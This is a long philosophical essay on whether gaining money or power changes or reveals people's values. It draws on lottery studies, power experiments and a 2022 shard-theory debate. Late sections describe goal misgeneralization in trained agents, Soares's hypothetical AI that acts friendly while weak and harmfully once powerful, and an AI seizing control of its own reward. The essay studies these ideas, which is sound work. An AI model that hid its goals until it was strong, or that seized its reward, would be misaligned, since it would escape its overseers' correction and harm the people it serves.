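The oldest argument for terminal goals is that explanations have to end somewhere. Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, there would be no end to it and our desires would be empty. Hume gives the example of a man who exercises for his health. He wants to be healthy because illness is painful, but if we ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give.

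Reasons that go round in a circle cannot give anything value unless something in the circle is worth having for its own sake. Suppose a man wants the dog only because it leads to company, and wants company only because it leads back to the dog. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much as one now, the dog is worth 0.9 times as much as company, and company 0.9 times as much as the dog. The dog is then worth 0.81 times as much as itself, which is possible only if it is worth nothing.

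This shows that an explanation of what someone wants has to stop, but not that it always stops in the same place. Otto's owner might say today that she just wants him to be well, and next year that she just wants not to be alone. A shard theorist could accept this.

The other reason to believe in terminal goals is that people differ in lasting ways. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2014) observed the same villagers in rural Vietnam on four occasions between 2005 and 2011, when they could give money or labour towards a bridge or money in an experimental game. People who gave more on one occasion tended to give more on others, years apart. This would be hard to explain if they made up their preferences from scratch each time, so something stable evidently influenced their giving. But it needn't have been a terminal goal, because a lasting wish for a good reputation or a lasting set of shards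 would produce the same pattern.

### What it would mean to be wrong about her

Suppose Otto's owner gives him away without a second thought, and her friends decide they had misidentified what she valued. If she had fixed terminal goals, this simply means that she wanted, say, company, when they thought she wanted Otto to be well.

If Allport is right, her friends also need to say when they were wrong. They might have described her correctly when Otto was six and incorrectly when he was one, or the other way round. A cynical friend who says she only ever wanted company, because that is why she bought him, may be mistaking the origin of her motive for the motive. If her attachment was stored value, her friends were right that she wanted Otto directly, but wrong to think this would last without the company through which she had learned to want him.

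If people construct many of their preferences when they need them, she may have had no settled view about giving Otto away until the question came up. In that case, her friends were wrong to assume there was already an answer.

On the shard theory, they may have been right about her on every evening they spent at her house. They saw her with Otto beside her, when her concern for him was active, and wrongly assumed that it would be just as strong in situations they hadn't seen. As on the misidentification reading, she need not have changed, but on the shard theory she had no hidden goal for them to miss. If they now conclude that company was her true goal all along, and that everything she did for Otto served it, they may be making the same mistake again.

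## When people gain money or power, do their values change or show themselves?

In the earlier example, an owner inherited a fortune, filled the house with friends and sent the dog to a shelter. To decide whether the owner's goals changed or we had misjudged them, it helps to know how quickly the owner lost interest in the dog, what the owner was like before the inheritance, and what happens if the money runs out.

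### What each reading predicts

If the misidentification reading is right, the owner only ever wanted company, so they should lose interest in the dog about as soon as the friends arrive. If the money runs out and the friends leave, the owner should want a dog again. Someone could have predicted this by testing the owner years earlier, perhaps by watching how they treated the dog during a week when the house was full of guests.

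If the owner's values changed, the same test would at first have shown that they looked after the dog whether or not there were guests. Their concern then faded over months of parties. Losing the money wouldn't bring it back, at least not straight away, because the owner would have to come to care about a dog again.

| | Misidentification | Value change |
|---|---|---|
| When conduct changes | As soon as the person knows the constraint has gone | Gradually |
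| If the money or power is lost | Conduct goes back | The change lasts |
| What a test before the gain would show | The goal that appears later | The old goal |

Someone who hides a goal until they can safely show it belongs in the middle column, though they may wait a while to be sure the danger has passed.

The first two rows are less reliable than they look, because a gradual change in values can produce a sudden change in conduct. Suppose a friend moves in next door to Anna, who at first values the dog at 9 and company at 0. Each month, she values the dog 1 less and company 1 more. After eight months, going to the dog and then on to company is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and going straight next door is worth 8, so she still goes to the dog. After nine months the figures are 8.1 and 9, so she goes next door.

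If the friend then moves away, Anna goes back to the dog, because it is again her only way to get company, and 8.1 is more than the 5 she gets from television. She has returned to her old routine because of her new goal, though her friends might take this as proof that she had only ever wanted company. The long delay after the friend arrived is a clue, but a test before then would be much better evidence.

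A person's conduct can also stay changed even though their goals haven't. Someone who has lost a fortune may want back a dog they gave up, but find that another family has adopted it.

### Tastes that never change

The most ambitious theory behind the misidentification reading is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes stay the same over a person's life and hardly differ between people. When conduct changes, they argue, an economist should look for a change in prices, incomes or skills instead of concluding that the person's tastes have changed.

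This sounds plainly false of music, since people often come to like it more as they hear more of it. Stigler and Becker answer that people want what they call music appreciation, rather than hours of listening as such, and that they produce it from their time and their skill as listeners. Suppose a unit of appreciation is always worth 1 to a woman, and an hour spent on anything else is worth 2. An hour of Mozart gives her one unit when she is a beginner and three after a few years. She now prefers Mozart to her other pastimes, although a unit of appreciation is worth the same to her as before. She also has a reason to listen in the early years, because each hour makes later hours more rewarding.

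Stigler and Becker explain their other examples in much the same way. They think people who buy new clothes every year always want social distinction, but the clothes that provide it keep changing. Older people may be slower than the young to adopt new ways, even if they are no more attached to tradition, because they have more skills suited to the old ways and fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

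The theory also distinguishes between getting richer through higher hourly pay and through a windfall. A lawyer whose hourly pay doubles gives up twice as much income for every hour spent walking the dog. If the lawyer then hires a dog walker, the higher pay can explain the choice, even if the lawyer cares about the dog as much as before. A lottery prize doesn't raise hourly pay, so it is a cleaner test of what people do when they simply have more money.

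Stigler and Becker's account of skill means that even slow, lasting changes don't prove that a person's values have changed. A rich man might spend years learning to enjoy sailing, then lose his money and still long for a boat. We would expect this if his values had changed, but also if his tastes had stayed the same and he had only become better at enjoying sailing.

The obvious objection is that such a theory can fit anything. If someone's behaviour changes while prices and income stay the same, an economist can always say that some unseen skill must have changed. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They argue that it is more disciplined than explaining behaviour by changes in taste, because the effects of prices and incomes follow rules. If a good becomes more expensive and nothing else changes, people should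 generally buy less of it, whereas a change in taste could lead them to buy more or less.

This is a good reason for economists to look for an explanation in prices before they turn to tastes. It isn't much evidence that people's deepest goals are fixed. A growing skill at enjoying Mozart is hard to tell from a growing taste for Mozart, and the difference may be partly a matter of wording. The theory also has trouble with an owner who would secretly pay for the medicine of a dog they will never see again. Skill at enjoying a dog's company can't explain that, so the economist would have to say that the owner gets something else from paying, such as peace of mind. Psychological egoists similarly propose another selfish motive when an experiment goes against them.

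To avoid this, we need cases where we can measure what changed and where nothing about the person caused the change. Lotteries come close to meeting both conditions.

### Would you work if you didn't have to?

In 1955 the sociologists Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss published the answers of about 400 employed American men to the question of whether they would keep working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably. Researchers now call this the lottery question, because later versions usually replace the inheritance with a lottery win. It is an imaginary version of the test in which we satisfy the further end first, since a man who works only for his wages has no reason to go on once he has the money.

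About 80 per cent of the men said they would keep working. *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011) reports that in later surveys the figure for Americans had fallen to about 72 per cent by 1980 and was 66 per cent more recently. *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working* (Harpaz, 2002) reports a figure of about 90 per cent in two surveys of Israeli workers.

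People who say they would work without pay may still value work largely as a means, because pay is only one of the things it leads to. *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job* (Vecchio, 1980) recounts Morse and Weiss's conclusion that work also lets people escape boredom, feel fulfilled and meet others. A hair salon owner told Gallup that he would be bored to tears without his business. If he meant that literally, he might sell the salon as soon as he found something else to keep him amused.

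People's answers are also only guesses about what they would do, so we need to look at people who have won.

### What lottery winners do

Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004), in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, wrote to people in Ohio and Iowa who had won the lottery between 1985 and 1999. They received usable replies from 117 winners, whose prizes averaged $3.63 million. Of these, 100 had kept working in some form, and 63 per cent of all 117 had kept the same full-time job. One winner, a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million, said that winning wouldn't affect his work habits or his goals in life.

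Winners of bigger prizes were more likely to stop working. Those who continued had won $2.59 million on average, so the 17 who stopped must have won nearly $10 million on average. Winners who said that work was important in their lives were less likely to stop, and this mattered most among those with the largest prizes. We would expect this if money shows who had been working mainly for the wages. People with small prizes have to keep working whether or not they want to, so their conduct tells us little about what they value.

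But Arvey and colleagues asked how important work was only after the win, in some cases more than ten years after. A winner who had left his job might play down its importance to justify leaving, or might have lost interest in work during years of leisure. Arvey and colleagues point out that people who had won more didn't rate work as less important, as would be expected if money had changed their attitude. With a sample of 117 people, this is only mildly reassuring. Only 16 per cent of the winners sent the questionnaire replied, and those who had kept their jobs may have been keener to say so. An earlier study by the sociologist Roy Kaplan (1978) found that nearly 80 per cent of million-dollar winners had quit.

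Official records avoid these problems. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, used Swedish registers to follow about 200,000 lottery players. They compared players who had faced the same odds, so that only chance decided who got more. Winners of one scratch-card game, for example, go on a television show and draw a second ticket worth 50,000 to 5 million kronor. The prizes of two people who draw under the same rules in the same year differ only by luck.

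Winners cut their earnings at once, by about 1.1 per cent of the prize each year, and the effect lasted for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Most of the drop came from working about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The same prize reduced the share of people in work by only about two percentage points. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer, occupation or industry, so there was little sign that they had been waiting for money before changing careers.

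*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used the tax records of 90,731 working-age people in the United States who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. It compared winners with people who won in later years and whose earnings had been following the same path. Winners earned about $3,800 a year less than they otherwise would have, a fall of 11 per cent. For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less each year.

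Most winners spread the money over many years, so Golosov and colleagues also worked out what people did with each extra dollar that they had to spend in a year without working for it. On average they earned 50 cents less, which saved them 10 cents in tax, and spent 60 cents more:

extra spending = 1.00 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60

Winners thus used a large part of the money to work less. Those with low incomes were the most likely to stop working altogether. For each extra $100,000 of wealth, the share of winners in work fell by 3.7 percentage points overall, by 5.2 in the poorest quarter, and by 2.3 in the richest quarter.

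These results show that work is partly a means to money for many people. Earnings fell within a year and then stayed roughly level, as we would expect if people had the same goals as before but more money. Cesarini and colleagues could account for their main results with a model in which preferences never change. If having money had gradually made people dislike work, earnings should have kept falling. They did fall a little further in the American data, but most of the drop came at the start.

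Neither study measured what people wanted before they won or tested what happened when the money was gone. Some winners do lose the money. Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba (2011) found that Floridians who won between $50,000 and $150,000 were less likely than small winners to go bankrupt in the first two years, but more likely in the three years after that. We would need to follow such winners' working hours as their money ran out to see whether their conduct goes back to what it was.

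### Do winners' opinions change?

A person's political views may seem closer to their values than their working hours do. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state. Those with larger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes and slightly more hostile to government redistribution. Their broader views about inequality and what the government should provide hardly differed from those of people who had won less.

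Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, found much the same among 3,362 people in Sweden who had taken part in lotteries 5 to 22 years earlier. The survey didn't mention lotteries, so it didn't prompt people to think about their winnings. Large prizes made people more negative about taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. The researchers detected no change in moral values or in the belief that hard work brings success, and winners were no more likely to vote or stand for office.

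A nurse who supports a wealth tax might turn against it after winning a fortune. The money may have changed her values, or she may always have disliked paying tax, which gave her no reason to oppose a wealth tax while she had no wealth. On that second view, her opinion of the tax was instrumental, and it changed because the tax would now fall on her. She may also have cared about equality both before and after the win, though not enough to pay for it herself.

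Brännlund and colleagues' data contain a hint of the reversal that the misidentification reading predicts. Opinions had moved more among people who had won recently, perhaps because earlier winners had already spent much of their money. But the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, and they compared different people rather than following the same ones as their wealth declined. The study found no effect on moral values, but these may still have shifted slightly, because a survey of this size could miss small changes. The effects on other political opinions mostly leaned to the right, though each was too uncertain to count on its own.

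### Giving people power

Unlike money, power is held over other people. The psychologist David Kipnis (1972) asked each of 28 students to manage a small group of workers they never met. Half of the managers could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them. The other half could only give instructions and try to persuade them. Kipnis set the workers' output in advance, and it was the same for every manager.

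Managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often. They also rated the workers' performance lower, attributed the workers' effort to their own control rather than to the workers' wish to do well, and were less interested in meeting them afterwards. Because the extra power was assigned at random, it probably caused these differences.

The results don't show that the managers' goals had changed, although Kipnis called them evidence that power corrupts. A manager who threatens to cut someone's pay, and then sees good work, may conclude that the threat produced it. This new belief would lower the manager's opinion of the worker without changing what the manager wanted for its own sake. Kipnis also had no measure of how these students treated people before, so we can't rule out that they would always have treated people this way, given the chance.

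The finding about low ratings has held up fairly well. Jennifer Georgesen and Monica Harris (1998) pooled experiments on the subject and found that people with more power tend to judge others more harshly and themselves more favourably. But power doesn't always make people careless about those below them. Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park (2001) found that people in powerful roles remembered more about the individuals they dealt with than people in weaker roles did.

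Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) looked for differences that existed before anyone had power. They used earlier questionnaires to identify students who tended to respond to other people's needs and students who preferred to give only as much as they got back. In one experiment, each student sat in a professor's office, in the professor's chair or the visitor's chair, and divided some tasks with another student who had supposedly not arrived yet. In the professor's chair, the students who tended to respond to others' needs took on more of the long tasks themselves, while those who preferred an equal exchange left more of them for the other student.

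Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) ran a similar study of moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. They had some students write about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pot. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if everyone took too many, the pot would run out.

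| Students wrote about | Weak moral identity | Strong moral identity |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | About 6.5 points | About 6.5 points |
| Having power | About 7.5 points | About 5.5 points |

DeCelles and colleagues also surveyed 173 working adults and found that power was associated with more self-interested behaviour at work among people with a weak moral identity, but not among those with a strong one.

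The results of both experiments fit the shard theory better than the misidentification reading, if having power made different values active in different students. An earlier measure did predict what people would do with power, which seems to favour the misidentification reading, but neither experiment removed a constraint. A student in the professor's chair was no freer to choose than one in the visitor's chair, and everyone in the points game could take the same ten points. If the students had only been waiting for a chance to act on their goals, they would have had that chance without being given power.

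A measure taken before people gain money or power can also predict whose values will change. Someone who cares little about being moral may be easier to corrupt without already being corrupt, just as someone with pale skin burns more easily.

The methods are also in some doubt. Neither experiment seems to have been repeated in a large, preregistered study. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) did repeat a different experiment that used the writing task, at twenty universities and online. In the original, people who had written about having power were worse at allowing for what others didn't know. The repetition found almost no difference. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated Bargh's best-known study of subtle cues, in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, and found the effect only when the experimenters expected it. These failures don't refute the studies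 of power and character, but they make it unwise to rely on brief experiments such as seating students in a large chair.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put people in charge of dividing money between themselves and their followers. These leaders could take more for themselves at a cost to the group as a whole. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second experiment, with 240 people, the researchers measured leaders' honesty beforehand and had them decide repeatedly. Honest leaders behaved better than the others at first, but they too got worse over time.

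Of these experiments, this one best distinguishes the readings, because it has both an earlier measure and a record over time. The difference at the start seems to have been there already. The later decline looks more like change, though not necessarily in terminal goals. Leaders may have learned that nobody would punish them, or got used to taking a little more each time. The experiment was also short, and nobody took the leaders' power away to see whether they improved.

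Close elections provide a longer-term test. Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016) had local politicians in Zambia play games for money, and compared those who had narrowly won an election with those who had narrowly lost. Narrow results are nearly a matter of luck, so the two groups should have been much alike beforehand. Those who had held office were more inclined to return favours. Holding office therefore seems to change how people deal with others, and not necessarily for the worse. The politicians may have come to value fairness for its own sake, or only learned that returning favours is useful in politics.

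### What Robert Caro saw

Robert Caro, who has spent most of his career writing about two powerful Americans, believes that power always reveals, though he no longer believes that it always corrupts. People seeking power have to hide whatever might put off those who could help them. Once they have enough power to do what they always wanted, we can see what that was.

Caro's main example is Lyndon Johnson. For his first twenty years in Congress, Johnson voted with other southerners against civil rights bills. As president he pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Caro thinks Johnson had wanted to help poor and dark-skinned Americans since 1928. That year he taught Mexican American children at a school in Cotulla, Texas, and put far more effort into it than the job required.

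Johnson's years in Cotulla offer some earlier evidence of his values, since he had little to gain there politically. Without them, ambition could explain his votes just as well. As a senator from Texas he needed the support of white Texans, and as a president who wanted to win the 1964 election he had to appeal to northern liberals, so gaining power replaced one constraint with another. However, a biographer who knows what Johnson did as president can look for an early episode that fits, and might have picked a different one if Johnson had blocked the bills.

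Robert Moses, the subject of Caro's earlier book *The Power Broker* (1974), fits the slogan less well. Caro describes Moses, who built many of New York's parks, bridges and expressways, as a young idealist who failed to achieve anything because he had no power. Moses then sought power to carry out his plans and, according to Caro, eventually came to want it for its own sake. If that is right, what began as a means became an end over decades of daily use, and power didn't reveal a goal that Moses had kept hidden.

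### How large were the gains?

A small gain in money or power may not reveal a person's hidden values. Ben, for example, would leave the dog only if he were offered good enough company elsewhere, and a small gain may not bring him such an offer.

Most lottery prizes are too small to let people live however they want. The median gain in Golosov and colleagues' sample was about $44,000, or roughly $1,900 a year over the rest of the winner's life. That might pay for a shorter working week, but few people could live on it without a job. Someone who would leave their job and home to travel if they had enough money could win such a prize and carry on exactly as before. Even the winners in Arvey and colleagues' survey, who had millions of dollars, still had to live among people whose affection they couldn't buy.

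The gains in the laboratory were smaller still, and lasted an hour or so. Johnson and Moses gained far more, but they had to keep the support of voters, legislators and the press, and both eventually lost their power. The hypothetical person in the 2022 argument could decide whether any dogs would exist in the future. Nobody has ever had that much control over the world, so we have no record of what people do with it.

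## Would a dog lover with far greater capability keep dogs?

There is no record of anyone that powerful, so the two sides in the 2022 exchange argued from how people come to have values and from cases in which people's conduct does not match their goals.

### Pope's argument

Soares had used evolution to support his warning about a sharp left turn in AI. Quintin Pope replied that evolution shaped people's goals only through how their brains learn and what they find rewarding. If we knew how a woman's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and everything that has happened to her, we would learn nothing more about her goals by finding out what natural selection had favoured. Similarly, someone who knows exactly what is in a soup can predict how it tastes without knowing who wrote the recipe.

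Pope thought learning within a single human life was a much closer parallel to AI training than evolution was, and AXRP describes this comparison as the focus of shard theory. To predict how training shapes an AI system's values, he gave roughly 66 per cent of the weight to evidence from single lives, 4 per cent to evolution, and 30 per cent to other sources such as economics, politics and microbial ecology, though he said he hadn't considered these figures very deeply. He admitted that human lives are all rather alike, which limits what we can learn from them, but he thought evolution had the same weakness to a greater degree.

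Pope thought that people's considered values resemble what they have found rewarding, and that gaining power doesn't change what they found rewarding in the past. He concluded that greater capability alone doesn't make people's values completely different from the ones they showed before.

This conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because it is compatible with goal B. A woman who still wants company has kept her values, and they are not alien, but she may no longer need a dog. To show that she would keep dogs, Pope needs to know which part of her happy years with them she came to value, because finding dogs rewarding could have led to any of the four goals.

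### Slightly different brains

A commenter objected that human lives look reassuring only because people have nearly the same reward circuits as one another. On this view, people stay kind to dogs because evolution gave them compassion that works in any surroundings, and a mind with different circuits might turn out very differently.

Pope replied that values don't seem to depend on such fine details. People born blind miss every reward that comes through sight, and their brains use the visual areas for other purposes, yet they grow up with human values. He also thought that slightly strengthening the circuits that reward someone for being with dogs would make that person like dogs a bit more, rather than want to fill the universe with tiny dog faces.

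Both examples change what people find rewarding but not their power, whereas the argument about the dog lover does the reverse. A woman who likes dogs 5 per cent more than her sister will probably treat them much as her sister would, as long as neither has much power over dogs in general. If both could redesign the species, they might behave very differently from each other. As we saw when Anna's tastes shifted month by month, a small difference in values can lead to quite different conduct.

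Pope also pointed out that reward circuits can't reward compassion itself, only actions that compassion probably caused. He thought this method was crude but worked. Suppose a boy picks up a whimpering puppy and it goes quiet. His brain may reward him whether he wanted to comfort the puppy or to stop the noise. Pope could reply that most people do end up compassionate, but we judge that from their conduct, so this won't persuade anyone who suspects that the boy just likes quiet.

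### Sugar without the calories

New inventions can separate things that used to go together. People evolved to like sweetness because it was a sign of calories, and then chemists made aspartame, which can sweeten food as much as sugar does with far fewer calories. Someone long ago who noticed that sweet foods were high in calories and expected this to continue would have been wrong. One of Pope's critics, who used this example in another discussion, accepted that we still mostly use real sugar but thought that people with unlimited capability would care only about its taste.

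A dog's greeting at the door may be like sweetness. At present, almost the only way to get that greeting is to keep a dog alive and reasonably content. A powerful person could get the greeting without the dog, and neighbours who had assumed the person cared about the dog's welfare would then have made the same mistake as the ancient observer of sweet foods.

But aspartame didn't change what people valued, since they liked sweetness before it and still do. The example supports Pope's view that values survive new abilities, and the commenter's view that observers can easily be wrong about what those values are. It doesn't show what a particular owner wants. A hungry hiker offered sugar or sweetener will take the sugar for the energy, and an owner with goal A would likewise turn down a greeting without a dog.

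Pope later developed his case against arguing from evolution in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. People today and their distant ancestors grew up with different experiences, so he didn't find it surprising that they behave differently. If he is right, birth control isn't an example of anyone's goals changing as they became more powerful.

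The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argued that if humans had used their growing abilities mainly to spread their genes, we would have changed our expectations about AI, so the fact that they didn't must also be evidence. Pope answered that an observation supports a theory only if the theory makes it more likely, and that human evolution would have gone much the same way whether or not Soares's general claim was true.

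Mowshowitz also claimed that people break with their past conduct as soon as they have a new option and know they can use it. The claim is about individual lives, which are the kind of evidence Pope prefers, but it seems too strong. Most of the lottery winners kept working and cut their hours a little, although few had won enough to live however they liked.

### Lives that never test the extremes

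The commenter who doubted the dog lover's motives thought that most people live in familiar circumstances, where it is hard to see a mismatch between what has shaped them and what they want. Pope can draw on billions of lives, but adding more lives of the same kind doesn't make such a mismatch easier to see, because none of those people could have had everything a dog gives them without a dog.

In a later discussion of human values, one participant was reassured by how rarely people behave well for 25 years and then turn on those close to them. Another replied that hardly anyone has the chance to gain enormous power by doing so. If people could take over the world by pretending to be kind for 25 years and then pressing a button, this participant expected that some would do it, though by no means all. So people who stay kind may be sincere, or they may never have had enough to gain from betraying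 anyone.

The same participant suspected the optimists of arguing in a circle. We infer human values from what most people do, then find it reassuring that most people act on those values. Similarly, if we call people dog lovers because they treat dogs well, we shouldn't be impressed that dog lovers treat dogs well.

### Trained systems in unfamiliar worlds

Pope and his critics discussed dog lovers mainly as evidence about AI. Researchers can test a trained system by moving it to a world where an old means is no longer useful, which they can't do with a person.

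Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The program earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. The original mazes could hardly have revealed this because, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains, when keys are scarce, a program that values them for their own sake still has good reason to open chests.

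More varied training can help. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program generally ignored the coin when it was moved elsewhere. When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned in short games to collect shields against monsters, and then collected too many in longer games. An agent whose training included times without monsters didn't do this.

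Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a fairly small language model find its way across a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association is closer to a habit than to valuing keys.

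If people are at all similar, we can learn more from an owner who nursed a dog through months when it offered no companionship than from one whose dog has always been fun.

### A button that kills everyone

Another commenter in the 2022 exchange, Logan, described a button that kills everyone else and stimulates the presser's reward circuits as much as possible. Logan thought most people wouldn't press it. Anyone who pressed it once would want to press it again, but knowing this doesn't make people want to press it the first time.

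Logan took the refusal to show that people don't aim at the reward that shaped them. They learn through reward to care about things in the world, including other people, and then act on that concern even when doing so brings them less reward. Logan thought this was good. Pope agreed that people often fail to maximise reward in new situations because they keep the values they learned in old ones. He would have worried more if they did maximise it, because a powerful AI that did the same would probably take control of its own reward as soon as it could.

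The commenter who doubted the dog lover saw mismatches like this as bad news, since people often end up with goals that their surroundings never encouraged. Pope answered that rewards and values can differ and still be related in a predictable way. The button doesn't settle this, because a single refusal shows that rewards and values differ, but not how well we could have predicted what the person values instead.

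A refusal is good evidence that someone has more than goal C, but it is little evidence of their attitude to dogs. An owner who wants only company or admiration would also refuse, because nobody would be left to provide either. A more relevant button would give the same pleasure but painlessly remove every dog and no people. An owner who wanted only a pleasant feeling would press it, while one with goal A wouldn't. More people would probably press this button than Logan's, though nobody in the exchange asked about it.

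Logan also suggested replacing the dog lover with someone who loves their family, and expected even more people to keep that value if they became powerful. The other commenter had said only that the happiness of dogs isn't a terminal goal for most people, so Logan doubted that the two disagreed.

The family version is easier to believe, partly because people don't usually treat relatives as replaceable. A father would be horrified by an offer to swap his son for a more affectionate and better-behaved one. Some dog owners buy another dog within a month of losing one, but others would be just as horrified by an offer to swap their dog, and Pope's claim fits those owners best.

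### What each owner would do

Suppose an owner can cure any disease, make any kind of creature, and produce any feeling or opinion in anyone. The four goals then lead to very different results:

| The owner's only goal | What happens to the dog | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A: the dog's welfare | It stays alive and well, perhaps for centuries | Nothing |
| B: company | It stays until the owner has a better companion | A friend, or a creature made to be good company |
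| C: a pleasant feeling | It stays until the owner can get a better feeling elsewhere | A more pleasing creature, or direct stimulation of the brain |
| D: good opinion | It stays while keeping it impresses people | Anything people admire more, or a change in what they admire |

Owners with goals B, C or D would keep a dog only if nothing else they could have suited them better, and greater capability would give them more alternatives. If every option were equally likely to suit the owner best, a dog would have one chance in ten against nine other companions, and one in a thousand against 999. Real dogs have an advantage because people have long bred them to be appealing, but somebody who can make any creature can copy whatever makes dogs appealing. They could start with a dog and give it a softer coat, no smell and a greeting that is always enthusiastic. After enough improvements it might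 no longer be a dog, which wouldn't matter to an owner who wanted only the feeling.

None of this tempts an owner with goal A, because a more delightful creature does nothing for the dog they already have.

An owner with goal D might lose interest in other people's good opinion as well as in the dog. Many people want others to think well of them partly because they need other people's help. If that was the owner's only reason, good opinion was a means of getting help, and an owner who no longer needed help could ignore it.

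Replacing a dog is also different from erasing dogs, and Pope thought a dog lover wouldn't erase them. An owner who found better company would have no reason to harm other people's dogs, and might stop thinking about them.

Caring about dogs for their own sake doesn't guarantee that the species survives, either. The widow devoted to her terrier would keep it alive, but might not care whether there were any other dogs. Her neighbour, who likes dogs in general, would want plenty of them. Her sister, who cares about the welfare of all dogs, could make every dog healthy, or stop breeding dogs and let the last ones die peacefully. Her choice would depend on whether she thinks a happy dog's life is good or only that a miserable one is bad.

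### What it costs to keep dogs

Most people have several goals, so it matters how a powerful person would divide up what they have. Suppose a man cares about dogs for their own sake, but gives them only a hundredth of the weight he gives to everything else. If each extra pound means less to him the more he has already spent on the same thing, we can describe him with logarithms:

satisfaction = 0.01 × ln(money for dogs) + ln(money for everything else)

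However rich he is, he gets the most satisfaction by spending just under 1 per cent of his money (0.01/1.01) on dogs. With £30,000 a year, that is about £297, which wouldn't be enough to keep a dog. With £30 million, it is about £297,000. His goals are the same in both cases, but people would call him a dog lover only when he was rich.

The result changes if the hundredth pound he spends on something is worth as much to him as the first:

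satisfaction = 0.01 × money for dogs + money for everything else

Now every pound he moves from dogs to something else gains him 1 and loses him 0.01, so he spends nothing on dogs, however rich he is.

The commenter expected a powerful dog lover to give up dogs for a truer goal. That makes sense if the truer goal can never be fully satisfied and dogs use resources that could serve it. But if the person's other wishes are easier to satisfy, even a mild concern for dogs may be enough reason to keep them, because dogs need almost none of a powerful person's resources.

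Pope thought it was safer for a mind to have a broad range of values, partly because different values can work together. An owner who wants a dog to be well, and also wants company and a pleasant evening, can get all three from a healthy dog. Greater power may also remove conflicts between an owner's goals. People who like French bulldogs now have to choose between a flat face and easy breathing. Somebody who could redesign the animal could have both, and would seem much kinder to dogs even though their values were the same.

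One of Pope's critics replied that a broader range of values is also more likely to include bad ones. An owner who loves to be needed, for example, might use the same power to keep a dog helpless.

### What counts as a happy dog

Even someone who wants dogs to be happy could do terrible things to them, given enough power. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares gives a similar example of an AI that tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens to their troubles while it is weak, then behaves horribly once it is strong.

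Soares gives two explanations. The AI may have cared about making people "happy", but in a sense that matched ours only in familiar cases, and so ended up shutting everyone in cells and pumping them full of opiates. Or it may never have been trying to make people happy, but had several other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance out as friendly behaviour until its new abilities upset the balance. One reader compared this to the alliance against the Nazis, whose members settled into a different arrangement once they had won.

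Dog owners could go wrong in two ways. Suppose a man wants dogs to be happy but thinks happiness is a wagging tail and a relaxed body. In ordinary life, this leads him to provide walks, play and good food. With unlimited power, he might keep every dog drugged in a warm kennel with its tail wagging. A woman who looks after her dog just as well may want only exercise, company and a friendly word from the neighbours. With unlimited power, she would forget the dog because she could get each of those things in a better way.

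Some of Soares's readers doubted that the two explanations were different, since the AI has the wrong goal from the start in both. With a person, we could learn more by telling him that the drugged dogs aren't enjoying their lives. If the man is horrified, he wanted them to be happy and had a false belief about what that involves. If he understands and carries on, he wanted wagging tails. Soares makes a similar point about AI, which could understand what people mean by happiness and still not care about it.

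### Changing one's own mind

Pope made an exception to his claim that a dog lover's values would survive, because he thought many people would harm themselves through reckless self-modification, given the chance. For example, a woman grieving for one dog might alter her brain to remove the pain, and find that she no longer felt anything for the dog she still had. Her greater capability would have made this change in her values possible.

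Pope can reply that capability alone didn't cause this, since she also had to be reckless. But anyone who can do almost anything can presumably alter their own brain, so that much power is hard to have without the risk of misusing this ability. If many people would misuse it, as Pope says, his exception covers many dog lovers.

An owner with goal A has a reason to avoid changes that would stop her caring about her dog, because she may then stop looking after it, which is bad by her present values. But she can only avoid changes she foresees. She might try a mild version of Logan's button, one that harms nobody, intending to press it only once. If she then spent her days pressing it and neglected the dog, her friends might wrongly conclude that she had never cared about dogs.
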